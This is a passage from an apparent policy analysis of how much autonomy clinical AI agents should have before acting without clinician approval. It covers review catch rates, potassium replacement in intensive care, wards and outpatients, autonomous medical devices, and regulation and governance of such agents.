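Evidence from ordinary practice is more reassuring, but limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients. The investigators looked for signs that physicians had copied the chatbot's assessments, and could not reliably distinguish those physicians' notes from notes written without the chatbot. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but similarity on average provides little information about what physicians do with the occasional wrong assessment.

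### Rare errors and long queues

Errors were far more common in the planted-error experiments than in a day of approving renewals in which 98 of every 100 orders are right. The AI advice was wrong in half of the cases for the treatment group in Pakistan, in a third of the intensive care scenarios and in 12 of the last 40 mammograms. Even CORA erred in one answer out of eight. Frequent errors give people a reason to stay alert that a doctor approving routine renewals lacks. The catch rate at a 2% error rate could therefore be well below the experimental figures, and it may fall further if clinicians lose the skill to judge such cases themselves.

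Tired or hurried reviewers may also miss more, but research has not settled this. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on automation bias in pathology, describes the findings on time pressure as inconsistent and suggests that the effect depends on the task or context. The evidence on cognitive load is also inconclusive.

If an agent makes errors in 2% of cases and a doctor catches 60% of them, the doctor catches one error for every 83 cases. At two minutes per case, each catch takes nearly three hours of reading. If an update cuts the error rate to 0.2%, each catch takes about 28 hours, even if the doctor still catches 60% of errors. The reading time is the same whether the doctor reviews cases before or after the agent acts, so this supports reviewing only a sample (Level 4) once errors are rare and mostly correctable.

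Workload also links values that are separate in the model. When more requests arrive than a doctor can read, either patients wait longer and D rises, or the doctor reads faster and s probably falls. A backlog in later review leaves patients on the wrong treatment for longer, which lowers r. A hospital comparing the two arrangements should therefore use figures from its busiest days as well as its average ones.

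Review can take up much of the time the agent was meant to save. In simulated consultations by Google researchers, described below, physicians took about 60% as long to review an AI system's work as physicians in an earlier study took to conduct an entire consultation by text. A Dartmouth-led team analysed more than 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care practices and found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and could add editing work, according to Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026).

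A hospital can measure its own catch rate by planting known errors among real cases at a realistic frequency and blocking them from reaching the pharmacy. It also needs local figures for r and D, because the experiments on written and simulated cases measured neither. For renewals, the hospital could measure how soon patients collect a prescription, how often staff can reach them by telephone, and how many run out of tablets while a request is waiting. A doctor who finds a wrong order the next morning but cannot reach the patient prevents little harm.

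### Clinician, AI, or both

Jia and colleagues argue that there is little evidence that keeping a human in every decision improves overall performance, and several trials support them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who could use GPT-4 with physicians who had only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median score among the 50 participants was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and that GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that in a later trial on managing patients, physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and did not automatically outperform GPT-4 alone.

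A better workflow can close much of this gap. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had the clinician and a customised GPT-4 analyse each case separately. The software then set out where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 clinicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 85% when the AI gave its analysis first and 82% when they gave theirs first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly different from the clinicians' scores with AI. Among clinicians who answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw the AI's analysis and fell in 12.

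CORA's results fit the same pattern. The published counts imply that its answers were right 87.5% of the time, against 82.6% for the physicians who could consult it. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten studies and also found that clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone. Clinicians with AI scored 4.9 points higher than unaided clinicians on combined measures of diagnosis and management. That estimate came from only two studies, and the predicted range for a new setting ran from 32 points worse to 41 points better.

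The experiment closest to Level 2 is Google's test of g-AMIE, reported in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025). g-AMIE interviews a patient and drafts a diagnosis and plan, but may not give individual medical advice. A physician then reads the transcript, edits the draft and decides whether to send it to the patient. Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. Independent physicians judged that the edits improved the diagnosis in only 4 scenarios and made it worse in 13. They also thought the reviewing physicians had failed to edit the notes appropriately in most cases.

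These results weaken the assumption that approval can only help, but they do not show that g-AMIE would have been safe without it. Vedadi and colleagues say that the study did not replicate existing practice and probably underestimated clinicians' abilities. Its reviewers could not examine anyone and were using an unfamiliar interface.

The intensive care simulation gives the best evidence that clinicians can catch an AI's errors, but the physicians who stopped 83% of unsafe recommendations also stopped 29% of safe ones. If they behaved the same way with an agent that erred in 2% of cases, they would stop about 301 of every 1,000 recommendations, and only 17 of those would be for unsafe doses. Real reviewers would probably become less suspicious of such an agent and stop fewer safe recommendations, and perhaps fewer unsafe ones too.

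Any comparison between reviewing and not reviewing should include wrong corrections. Let f be the share of correct actions that a reviewer wrongly changes and K the harm from each such change. Approval is then better than no review only if e × s × H exceeds D + (1 − e) × f × K plus the cost of the reviewer's time. Because correct actions vastly outnumber errors, f matters even when it is small. With f at 2% and K at 50, wrong changes add 0.98 units of harm per case, which cancels most of the 1.2 units that approval saves.

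Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from what they measure. An average score puts a slightly incomplete list of diagnoses and a lethal dose on the same scale, but hospitals require approval mainly to stop the lethal dose. The written cases also favour the AI because someone has already gathered the relevant facts. In practice, a renewal agent might lack a laboratory result that the patient's own doctor remembers. The evidence therefore supports approval more strongly for catching dangerous, recognisable errors than for improving ordinary decisions. To get that benefit, hospitals must give reviewers the information they need to recognise errors and discourage them from rewriting acceptable work.

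### Accountability, consent and shared errors

The model adds up harm but does not account for who is responsible for it. Yang, Liu and Liu (2026) warn in *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* that responsibility becomes hard to locate when harm arises from the combined choices of a developer, the hospital that configured the software and the clinician who used it. Approval at least identifies someone who looked at the case and could have refused. A hospital may reasonably require approval for this reason even where the model estimates that later review would cause less harm, provided the clinician has the time and information to refuse.

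The model also does not account for patients' consent. It treats a unit of harm as equally bad whether or not the patient agreed to the arrangement, and it lets one patient's gain offset another's loss. With later review instead of prior approval, most patients get their drugs sooner, but a few take something they should not have. Some patients would accept that risk for a faster renewal and others would want a doctor to decide first, so a lower average loss does not settle what to tell them or whether to offer them a choice.

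The model also assumes that errors occur independently, but one fault can affect many cases at once. Suppose an update makes an agent ignore old potassium results, and 20 of the day's 200 renewals are wrong for that reason. A doctor who approves each renewal and catches 60% of such errors will almost certainly notice one early and can stop the agent. If the review happens the next day, all 20 orders will already have gone out, and a doctor who reads a random sample of 10 of the 200 renewals has slightly less than an even chance of catching a faulty one. A doctor approving each renewal may still approve all 20 faulty ones, however, if the screen does not show when the patient last had a potassium test.

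Reviewers and software can also share blind spots for less obvious reasons. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure this overlap before adopting a model, by recording a clinician's unaided decision and the model's decision on the same cases and comparing both with a reference standard. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%, about twice the 0.71% expected if their errors were independent. The clinician would have been right on 60 of the model's 75 errors. A clinician reviewing the model's decisions would therefore catch at most about 80% of its errors, even without automation bias, unless seeing the model's answer helps the clinician spot the mistake.

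The CORA counts allow a rough version of this test. Physicians and CORA were both wrong in 44 answers, compared with about 27 expected if their errors were independent. Several physicians answered the same questions, so the comparison is imprecise, but it suggests that some questions were difficult for both.

Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance. This threshold is hard to apply because they also require the result to be statistically clear. At the error rates in their example, even a clinician and model whose errors were fully independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% with 20,000. Few hospitals could check 20,000 cases for a single agent. A smaller audit can still identify the kinds of case in which both tend to fail, and the hospital can avoid using the agent for them.

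A second AI system cannot easily replace the human reviewer. Amoei and colleagues cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which the models' errors were more like one another than like physicians' errors. An AI system can also repeat the conclusions of the person it is meant to check. In a sample of 58 cases from the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, and in 3% when it answered first.

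Amoei and colleagues recommend that human reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the model's, to keep the two independent. That takes more work than approving a finished order. It may also lower reviewers' performance, since clinicians in Everett's trial scored 8.9% higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. But higher average scores may not mean that clinicians catch more errors, and the trial included no deliberately wrong advice to test this.

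## How the care setting changes the level

Prior approval is worthwhile when the harm it prevents outweighs the drawbacks of waiting for it, and both depend on where the patient is. Festor and colleagues argue that a system's level of autonomy is meaningful only in relation to its task and the environment where it works. A level that suits an agent in an outpatient clinic may therefore be wrong for the same agent doing the same task in a care home.

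### Seven features of a setting

How ill patients are mostly determines how much harm an error does. A dose of a blood-pressure drug that leaves a healthy adult feeling faint could kill a patient in shock. How quickly patients deteriorate is a separate factor from how ill they are. Someone with advanced cancer may be gravely ill and change little from week to week, while a healthy person having a severe allergic reaction can die within minutes. Where patients deteriorate quickly, waiting for approval does more harm, but reviewing the agent's actions afterwards also prevents less harm, so speed alone doesn't determine the authorisation level.

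Monitoring determines how soon the effect of a wrong order is noticed, but limiting the harm also depends on the ability to rescue the patient. Settings with good monitoring can usually rescue patients too, but not always. For example, a home sensor may detect a dangerous heart rhythm at 3 a.m. when the nearest ambulance is 40 minutes away.

An incomplete record makes the agent err more often. The reviewer usually works from the same record, so approval adds little protection unless the reviewer can examine the patient or ask questions.

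Having staff at hand helps with both kinds of review, because a doctor on the unit can approve an order within a minute or catch a bad one soon afterwards. But that doctor may be busy. *Guiding Efficient, Effective, and Patient-Oriented Electrolyte Replacement in Critical Care* reports that each intensive care provider often makes more than 100 decisions a day.

Patients are often the last check on an order. An outpatient may notice that the tablets look different and ring the pharmacy, but a sedated patient, a small child or a person with dementia usually can't. Their vulnerability favours stricter approval even when the illness is mild.

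The table compares six settings on these features. The entries describe typical conditions, but a well-equipped ward may have more in common with intensive care than with another ward.

| Setting | Illness and speed | Monitoring and record | Staff, rescue and vulnerability | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | Very ill; can worsen in minutes | Continuous monitoring; detailed recent data | Staff at the bedside; fast rescue; patients often sedated | Looser for small, adjustable steps; strict for anything irreversible |
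| Emergency department | Mixed; some worsen in minutes | Good monitoring for the sickest; history often missing | Doctors present but busy; fast rescue | Strict where the decision depends on history |
| General ward | Moderately ill; hours | Checks every few hours; fairly full record | One nurse for many patients; thin cover at night | Strict for drugs that act faster than the checks |
| Outpatient clinic | Mostly stable; weeks | Occasional tests; record may omit other providers | Staff in office hours; patients can report problems | Approval costs little because most decisions can wait |
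| Care home | Frail; hours to weeks | Few tests; records split between home and doctor | Few clinicians on site; many residents cannot speak up | Strict for most changes to treatment |
| Telehealth or home | Varies widely | Mostly the patient's own account, sometimes a sensor | Nobody present; rescue means an ambulance | Strict, unless a sensor closely tracks the result |

### One potassium order in three settings

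Too little or too much potassium in the blood can disturb the heart's rhythm. The normal range is about 3.5 to 5.0 millimoles per litre. An agent might read each new result and order replacement potassium when the level is low.

#### Intensive care

A program in Groningen in the Netherlands came close to this two decades ago. Hoekstra, Vogelzang and colleagues (2010), in *Implementation and evaluation of a nurse-centered computerized potassium regulation protocol*, describe how two intensive care units added potassium to a program called GRIP, which they already used to control blood sugar. After each blood test, the program worked as follows:

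1. It took the latest potassium and kidney results from the hospital's computers and asked the nurse how much urine the patient had passed and whether a machine was doing the work of the kidneys.
2. If potassium was below 3.8 mmol/L, it advised an infusion, at a faster rate the lower the level. Between 3.8 and 4.5 it advised continuing at the recent average rate, adjusted for kidney function, and above 4.5 it advised stopping. For patients with poor kidney function it lowered the target range by 0.2.
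3. It set a time for the next test.
4. It told the nurse to notify a doctor if potassium was below 2.8 or above 6.0, or if the infusion rate exceeded 12 mmol an hour.

The nurse then set the pump. The cycle took about four minutes, including the blood sugar step, and nurses repeated it about six times a day.

Before the change, doctors decided each patient's potassium every morning, and nurses often called them again at night. Afterwards, doctors' formal involvement fell from 1.3 times per patient per day to 0.04. Potassium control also improved. Low readings fell from 2.4% to 1.7%, high readings fell from 7.4% to 4.8%, and the share of time patients spent above 6.0 mmol/L fell from 2.2% to 1.0%. The comparison covered 775 patients before the change and 1,435 after it, but it had no control group, and nurses tested slightly more often afterwards (5.9 times a day instead of 5.3). Hospital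 deaths did not change significantly.

GRIP was at Level 1 on the working scale because a nurse carried out every change. After the first five weeks, however, nurses followed its advice unaltered more than 95% of the time. Either the advice was good or nurses had stopped questioning it, and the published figures fit both explanations.

An agent that set the pump itself within the same limits could reasonably operate at Level 3, with a nurse reviewing each change soon afterwards. The units get results within minutes, repeat the test about every four hours, and have someone close by who can stop the pump. But they used a concentrated solution, 50 mmol in 50 millilitres, often through a tube into a large vein. A tenfold error in the rate could stop the heart long before the next test, so the pump would need a fixed limit that the agent cannot change.

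Thongprayoon and colleagues suggest a similar safeguard, a fixed rule that forbids giving potassium when the patient's blood level is above 5.5. That rule would fail if staff had mixed up two patients' samples. GRIP printed bar-coded labels for the syringes to make such a mix-up less likely.

The right target can also change. *Restrictive Potassium Supplementation Strategy in a General Intensive Care Unit* reports that Guy's and St Thomas' hospitals in London lowered their threshold for intravenous potassium from 4.5 to 3.6 mmol/L in July 2025, after reviewing a randomised trial. A patient at 3.7 would have qualified for potassium under the old London threshold and under GRIP, but not under the new guideline. Clinicians there may still choose a higher target, for example when a patient is at high risk of dangerous heart rhythms. An agent's authorisation should therefore specify the target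 it works to and who can change that target for a particular patient.

Doctors' orders are an imperfect standard for judging an agent's. Khashashneh, Kharabsheh and colleagues (2026), in *Green-Lyte*, studied the intensive care units of a cancer hospital in Jordan, where about a quarter of potassium doses were given without low blood potassium or another documented reason. The share fell to a fifth after the hospital introduced written criteria. Pharmacists there assess each doctor's order before staff give the drug, except in critical emergencies, and it would be odd to exempt an agent's orders from that check.

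#### General ward

A wrong potassium order can go unnoticed for much longer on a ward than in intensive care, although ward patients are usually less ill. Pfizer's *Prescribing Information* for intravenous potassium sets a limit of 10 mmol an hour and 200 mmol a day for patients whose serum potassium is above 2.5 mmol/L. If an agent wrongly starts an infusion at 10 mmol an hour, an intensive care patient receives about 40 mmol before the next routine test. On a ward that tests once a day, the patient would reach the daily limit after 20 hours, before the next test.

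Laboratory delays add to the problem. At the hospital in *Prevention and Control System of Hypokalemia in Fast Recovery After Abdominal Surgery*, potassium results came back two hours after staff sent the sample, until a new system cut this to within 60 minutes. If the agent's order has pushed potassium too high, doctors should recheck the level one to two hours after starting treatment, according to *Hyperkalemia Among Hospitalized Patients and Association Between Duration of Hyperkalemia and Outcomes*. If results take two hours, doctors would learn whether the treatment had worked three or four hours after starting it. The same study linked longer periods of high potassium to worse outcomes, but it was retrospective and could not show that the longer duration caused them.

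Intravenous potassium on a ward should stay at Level 2. Potassium tablets act more slowly, so a hospital could consider Level 3 for a patient with healthy kidneys if staff have already booked a test for the next morning. For a patient whose potassium is so low that the heart tracing has changed, the label for intravenous potassium permits up to 40 mmol an hour, but only with continuous heart monitoring. Many ward beds lack this monitoring, so the agent should call a doctor instead of ordering anything.

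#### Outpatients

Follow-up is the weak point when an agent treats outpatients with mildly low potassium. This otherwise looks like the safest setting to let it act, because these patients feel well and take tablets at home. *Biochemical monitoring after initiation of aldosterone antagonist therapy* (Sinnott, Mansfield and colleagues, 2017) followed 10,546 patients in British general practice who were already taking lisinopril or a similar drug and then started spironolactone or a related drug, which makes the kidneys retain potassium. Only 31% had a blood test within two weeks, and 64% within two months. Patients whose potassium was already high were no more likely than others to have the early test. Of all patients tested within two months, 2% had a potassium level of 6.0 or more, and about half of these stopped the new drug within 30 days of the test.

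If untested patients had dangerous levels equally often, practices would have found the problem within two months and then stopped the drug in only about a third of affected patients. Some doctors may have lowered the dose instead, which the study did not count as stopping. The data also end in 2014. Testing was much better in *Real-World Sacubitril/Valsartan Adoption and Post-Initiation Dose Reassessment and Titration in Heart Failure*, a more recent study of 221 patients on a heart failure drug. Clinicians ordered a kidney and potassium test within 14 days for 81% of patients, and 75% completed it, which left a quarter without a timely result.

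A result also helps only if someone acts on it. *The role of patiromer* found a documented outpatient response for only five of nine kidney patients whose potassium was 6.0 or more. Nine patients are too few to estimate a rate, but a hospital can easily make the same count from its own records.

Outpatient records are also less complete. *Mineralocorticoid Receptor Antagonists in Chronic Kidney Disease* warns about over-the-counter potassium products and anti-inflammatory painkillers, which an agent would not know about unless it asked. Some patients also have unusual potassium targets. *Effects of plasma potassium on myocardial function* is a substudy of a trial that deliberately kept potassium in the upper part of the normal range. In the treatment group, 70 of the 144 patients took both a potassium supplement and a drug that makes the body retain potassium. An agent that did not know the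 target might mistake this combination for an error.

Waiting a day for approval makes almost no difference to most of these patients, so Level 2 is the better choice even though they are the least ill of the three groups. A clinic could argue for Level 3 if it can show that nearly all patients complete the follow-up test and that staff act on the results.

| | Intensive care | General ward | Outpatient |
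|---|---|---|---|
| Usual form | Infusion by pump | Infusion or tablets | Tablets |
| Next potassium result | About 4 hours | Often the next day | Weeks, or never |
| Who can stop a wrong order | A nurse close by | A nurse, if someone notices | The patient, if staff can reach them |
| Cost of waiting for approval | Possibly high at night | Low to moderate | Usually very low |
| Reasonable starting level for an agent with good test results | 3, within fixed limits | 2 for infusions; perhaps 3 for tablets | 2 |

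### Do sicker patients need stricter approval?

Thongprayoon and colleagues take the usual view that critical care may require stricter approval thresholds than monitoring chronic disease across a population. *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* goes further and says that AI systems in critical care should be decision support tools rather than autonomous agents.

Errors do more harm to very ill patients, who have little physiological reserve. The software may also make more errors in intensive care, because developers train most models for that setting on data from single centres or narrow groups of patients, and performance can drop elsewhere. There is little proof so far that these models improve survival.

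But the comparison between critical care and chronic disease monitoring changes the action as well as the setting. Monitoring a population mostly means reading data and flagging gaps, while critical care means changing treatment, which would need stricter approval anywhere. The potassium example keeps the action roughly the same, and there later review is easiest to defend for the sickest patients. Festor and colleagues also describe intensive care ventilators that reduce their own support as a patient recovers, without continuous human oversight. They add that when such a system signals that it needs help, the help must arrive within a delay the patient can tolerate. An intensive care unit can meet that condition more easily than a clinic that closes in the evening.

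Three devices that already act without a clinician's approval provide a further test.

#### Automated defibrillators

An automated external defibrillator analyses the heart rhythm of someone who has collapsed and determines whether an electric shock could correct it. Fully automatic models then give the shock after a spoken warning. Semi-automatic models wait for a bystander to press a button, but the bystander can't judge the rhythm or override a decision not to shock. The button gives people time to stand clear and is not clinical approval in the sense of Level 2.

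These patients are critically ill, and nobody reviews the decision in advance because there is no time. Without cardiopulmonary resuscitation, the chance of surviving falls by roughly 7 to 10% for every minute without a shock. The device also has an unusually narrow function. It reads one signal, chooses between two actions, and comes with instructions to attach it only to people who are unresponsive and not breathing normally.

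In the United States, the FDA places these defibrillators in Class III, its highest risk class. Since a 2015 order, manufacturers have had to obtain premarket approval, the agency's most demanding review. The FDA had received about 72,000 reports of device failures in the decade before the order. Regulators thus required stricter proof that the device works while allowing looser approval of each shock.

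#### Automated insulin delivery at home

People with type 1 diabetes can wear a glucose sensor and an insulin pump linked by software that adjusts the dose every few minutes. Many systems also give small correction doses automatically. In most of them, the user still has to announce meals, and a clinician prescribes the system and helps set it up.

Software that doses insulin at home is a good candidate for acting on its own, even though insulin can kill and the patient may be asleep and alone. This is because the sensor soon shows the effect of each dose, the system can suspend insulin when glucose is falling, and the user can eat sugar to raise it. The software also mainly takes over work that patients did themselves, since no doctor ever approved each dose at home. In a six-month trial with 168 patients, published in 2019, those using one such system spent 71% of the time in the target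 glucose range, compared with 59% for those using a sensor and a pump without the automation.

The FDA granted premarket approval to the first automated insulin delivery system in September 2016, and in 2019 created a Class II category for the controlling software, with special requirements on accuracy, communication between devices, and handling of missing data. The case for autonomy is weaker when the wearer cannot respond to an alarm. A care home resident with dementia could wear the same pump and have much less protection, unless staff respond instead.

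#### Retinal screening in primary care

Diabetes can damage the retina without early symptoms. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina taken in a primary care clinic and gives a result without an eye specialist reading them. The result is advice either to see a specialist or to be screened again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, the software gives no result. The authorisation covers adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinal disease, and the FDA put the software in Class II with special requirements. Similar products have followed.

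In the trial behind the decision, which enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites, the software detected 87% of patients with more than mild disease, missing about one in eight, and correctly cleared 91% of the others. Regulators could accept these error rates partly because the disease usually progresses slowly, so the next annual screening offers another chance to catch it, and because a false alarm leads only to an eye examination. Patients who don't return miss that second chance, so the same product is less safe in a clinic with poor attendance.

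#### What the devices have in common

Each of these devices has a narrow task and works from measurements made for that task. In each case, either waiting for a clinician would defeat the purpose or there is time to recover from a mistake. Severity of illness does not explain what the devices may do alone. Retinal screening fits the usual view that software can have more freedom when patients are stable, but the defibrillator contradicts it, and the freedom given to insulin delivery depends more on the sensor than on how ill the user is.

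That supports a narrower version of the rule. Sicker patients need stricter approval when a decision depends on judgement or on an incomplete history, when the action is hard to reverse, and when a clinician can decide in time. It gives no reason to require a signature for every small pump adjustment on a closely monitored unit. The devices also don't justify letting a general-purpose agent act alone, because none of them has to diagnose a patient from an incomplete medical record.

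### When there are too few clinicians

Wu and colleagues suggest that medical robots and AI may improve access to care, particularly where resources are scarce, and Utah gives access as a reason for its prescribing pilots. Access is also an argument for autonomy, because if nobody is available to approve an agent's order, requiring approval leaves the patient without treatment. An agent that is right 98% of the time may be much better than no treatment. The same argument applies at night on a city ward where one doctor covers 100 patients.

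A place without enough clinicians to approve orders also lacks the people who would notice a bad one. Blood tests take longer to arrange, staff have less time to phone patients, and the nearest intensive care bed may be hours away. Small hospitals also tend to have less capacity to govern AI. The British potassium figures are a warning because they come from a country where every patient can register with a general practice.

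Both sides can be right about the same clinic. In an invented example, let e be the agent's error rate and H the harm from an uncorrected error, as before. Let q be the share of patients who would go untreated without the agent, B the benefit of correct treatment, and c the share of an error's harm that local staff would prevent by noticing it and acting. Assume, generously to the clinicians, that they make no mistakes, and that a wrong order brings no benefit. Letting the agent act alone is then better than leaving things as they are when

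(q − e) × B > e × (1 − c) × H

Suppose e is 2%, H is 100 and B is 2. In a city clinic where 5% of patients go untreated and staff prevent 80% of the harm from errors, the gain is 0.06 and the loss is 0.40, so the agent should not act alone. In a remote clinic where 60% go untreated, the gain rises to 1.16. If staff there prevent only 20% of the harm, the loss is 1.60 and the agent does more harm than good. If they prevent half of it, the loss is 1.00 and the agent does more good than harm. But if poor records also double the agent's error rate to 4%, the loss rises to 2.00 and the gain falls to 1.12.

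The shortage alone therefore decides nothing. An organisation that wants to use it as a reason for looser approval should first find out:

- how many patients go untreated now and what happens to them, since a three-week wait is harmful for some conditions and trivial for others;
- whether a clinician elsewhere could approve cases remotely in the time available;
- how often the agent errs on local patients with local records, which silent running can measure;
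- how many patients complete their follow-up tests, and how often staff act on a bad result;
- how long it takes to get a patient to a place that can treat the worst likely error.

Remote approval deserves the most attention because it means a clinic with no doctor on site doesn't have to choose between an unsupervised agent and no care. A doctor 300 kilometres away can approve a potassium order for an outpatient the same day. Remote approval helps less when a patient needs a decision within minutes and nobody nearby can carry it out.

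The answers will also differ between actions in the same clinic. *From chat to act* (Madrid-García, Benavent and Merino-Barbancho, 2025) describes a hypothetical agent that handles a suspected case of giant-cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause blindness. Without human intervention, it finds the latest blood result, checks the record for reasons to avoid steroids and reserves an ultrasound appointment. A mistake in any of these steps is fairly easy to correct, and the agent saves scarce staff time. A remote clinic could let an agent book potassium tests in the same way. But if the clinic can't get the results back within a week, it should not let the agent start potassium tablets without a clinician's approval.

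## What institutional governance must be able to do

Regulators, licensing law and insurers set the highest authorisation level a clinical agent can have. Within that limit, an institution such as a remote clinic chooses which actions its agent can take alone. How close to the limit the institution can safely go depends partly on its governance.

### Who may grant a level

In the United States, much depends on whether the law treats the software as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support software from the definition of a device. FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which software qualifies for the exclusion. CITI Program, a compliance training provider, summarises four criteria for it. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work from recognised medical information, must support a clinician's decision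 without driving it, and must let the clinician see the reasons for a recommendation.

An agent at Level 1, and perhaps one at Level 2, could meet all four criteria. At Levels 3 to 5 the agent acts before any clinician has judged the case, so it can hardly count as support for the clinician's decision. Software that makes recommendations to patients is generally a device as well. The FDA became more lenient in its January 2026 revision towards software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, according to the National Law Review, but the agency also considers how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is.

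A device may still act alone if the FDA authorises it to, as the defibrillators, insulin systems and retinal software do. Their narrow tasks made them practical to test. In an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, the FDA conceded that the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large for such testing, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*.

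The FDA's paper suggests judging risk by how autonomously a function acts and how much harm a wrong output could do (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). It also floats a competency assessment loosely modelled on how physicians are trained and evaluated. It only asks questions about agents, including whether multi-step action, the use of outside tools and fewer chances for human review call for extra oversight (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, 2026). FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* points out that the paper is not even draft guidance, and that some of its ideas for monitoring devices after sale may need new legal powers. Comments were due by 19 October 2026.

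State law determines who may prescribe, and it generally assumes a licensed human. Utah's waiver shows that a state can relax this requirement. The state's Medical Licensing Board learned of the Doctronic agreement only after it had taken effect, and in April 2026 asked the state to suspend the pilot, TechTarget reported. States were considering more than 250 bills on AI by mid-2026, according to an interview published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) explains that the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would let AI systems prescribe without human sign-off.

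A regulator should be able to tighten rules on a new technology more easily than it can loosen them. Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026) would do the reverse by requiring a supermajority vote for any rule that restricts what medical AI may do. The requirement is meant to stop doctors from using safety rules to keep out competition. Doctors do have a financial interest here, but the requirement would apply even when a regulator has new evidence of harm.

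Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) interprets this as oversight by people who can genuinely understand the system's output, intervene and override it. Article 14 does not require a signature on every decision, so it could permit Level 3 or 4 where the override works. The paper gives August 2026 as the start date, but an amending law has since postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, or on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, including medical devices.

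In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency treats software with a medical purpose as a medical device. It has run the AI Airlock scheme to test how its rules work for AI products, and in September 2025 it launched a national commission to advise on new rules. British law also reserves prescribing for registered professionals, so an agent can prepare a renewal but cannot prescribe.

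Insurers can allow an agent less autonomy than the law does. A liability insurer might refuse to cover orders that no clinician approved, and a health insurer might refuse to pay for them. Unclear contracts make such refusals more likely. Mello found Utah's contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. A hospital should therefore get its insurer's written agreement before moving an agent to Level 3.

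### Licences and hospital privileges

Bressman and his co-authors propose that regulators license clinical AI in much the way they license doctors and nurse practitioners. As Penn LDI summarises the proposal, an agent would go through these stages:

1. The developer shows that the agent passes technical tests of defined competencies, the equivalent of national board examinations.
2. The agent works under supervision at an accredited "implementation center", the equivalent of a medical residency.
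3. A new federal board licenses it for named functions and patient groups, with a stated degree of autonomy.
4. Each health system's AI committee decides which of those functions to allow locally, monitors the results, and can withdraw permission.
5. The developer repeats updated tests every year and reports clinical results. The board can demand changes, place the agent on probation or revoke its licence.

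The supervising clinician and the institution would be liable for higher-risk functions or under a restricted licence. Liability would shift to the developer when the agent acted more independently.

The fourth stage copies hospital privileges, which are a hospital's permission for a particular clinician to perform particular procedures. A surgeon's licence covers surgery in general, but a hospital may limit that surgeon to removing gallbladders and not allow liver operations. Similarly, an agent licensed to renew blood-pressure drugs could have privileges in a general clinic but not in a kidney clinic. Privileges closely resemble authorisation levels, which also specify the action, the setting and the review required. Hospitals already have committees of senior clinicians who grant and withdraw privileges, and Gold (2026) raised the question of their role in overseeing AI with the American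 Medical Association's medical staff section in *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*.

Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel endorsed licensing in *JAMA* in April 2026. Under their proposal, as Bergman explained it to Penn LDI, an agent would first have to score at or above the median of recent human candidates on all three steps of the American medical licensing examination. It would then treat patients under supervision in the clinic that wants to use it. If it did well, it would receive a licence for a limited scope in that setting, renewable every year or two. The licence might, for example, allow it to take histories and recommend next steps, but not to prescribe without a clinician. Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developers' fees, whose certificates would bind the states.

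Passing an examination is weaker evidence of competence for a model than for a doctor. A doctor who passes has almost always learned to notice when a blood test is a year old, but a model can score well on written cases and still miss this. The vendor can also replace the model overnight, so the one in use may not be the one that was examined. The supervised period and the local privileges therefore provide better evidence than the examination score.

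The two versions also differ on where supervised practice should happen. Bergman's example is a rural health centre that has lost most or all of its physicians and would struggle to find clinicians to review an agent's cases. Bressman's implementation centres would have the reviewers, but their patients and records might differ from those of the rural centre, and Bergman calls local validation non-negotiable. A workable scheme would probably need both, with most of the testing at an implementation centre and a shorter local trial under remote review.

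Neither proposal is law, but privileges need no new legislation because a hospital can already decide what its own agents may do. Bergman argues for governing agents at this level in his criticism of a White House order on reviewing powerful AI models. He argues that such review examines the model, but "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer".

### Seven abilities and how to test them

A hospital needs seven abilities before it lets an agent act without prior approval. It is easy to write a policy for each, so the table pairs each ability with a test and a hypothetical failure the test would expose.

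| Ability | Test | Failure the test would expose |
|---|---|---|
| A named owner for each agent | Pick an agent at random and telephone its owner | The owner changed jobs in March and nobody took over |
| An inventory of agents and their permissions | Compare the register with every software account that used the record system this month | An agent approved for scheduling can also send prescriptions |
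| Logs that allow staff to reconstruct an action | Choose one of last month's renewals and explain it from the log alone | The log shows the order but not which potassium result the agent read |
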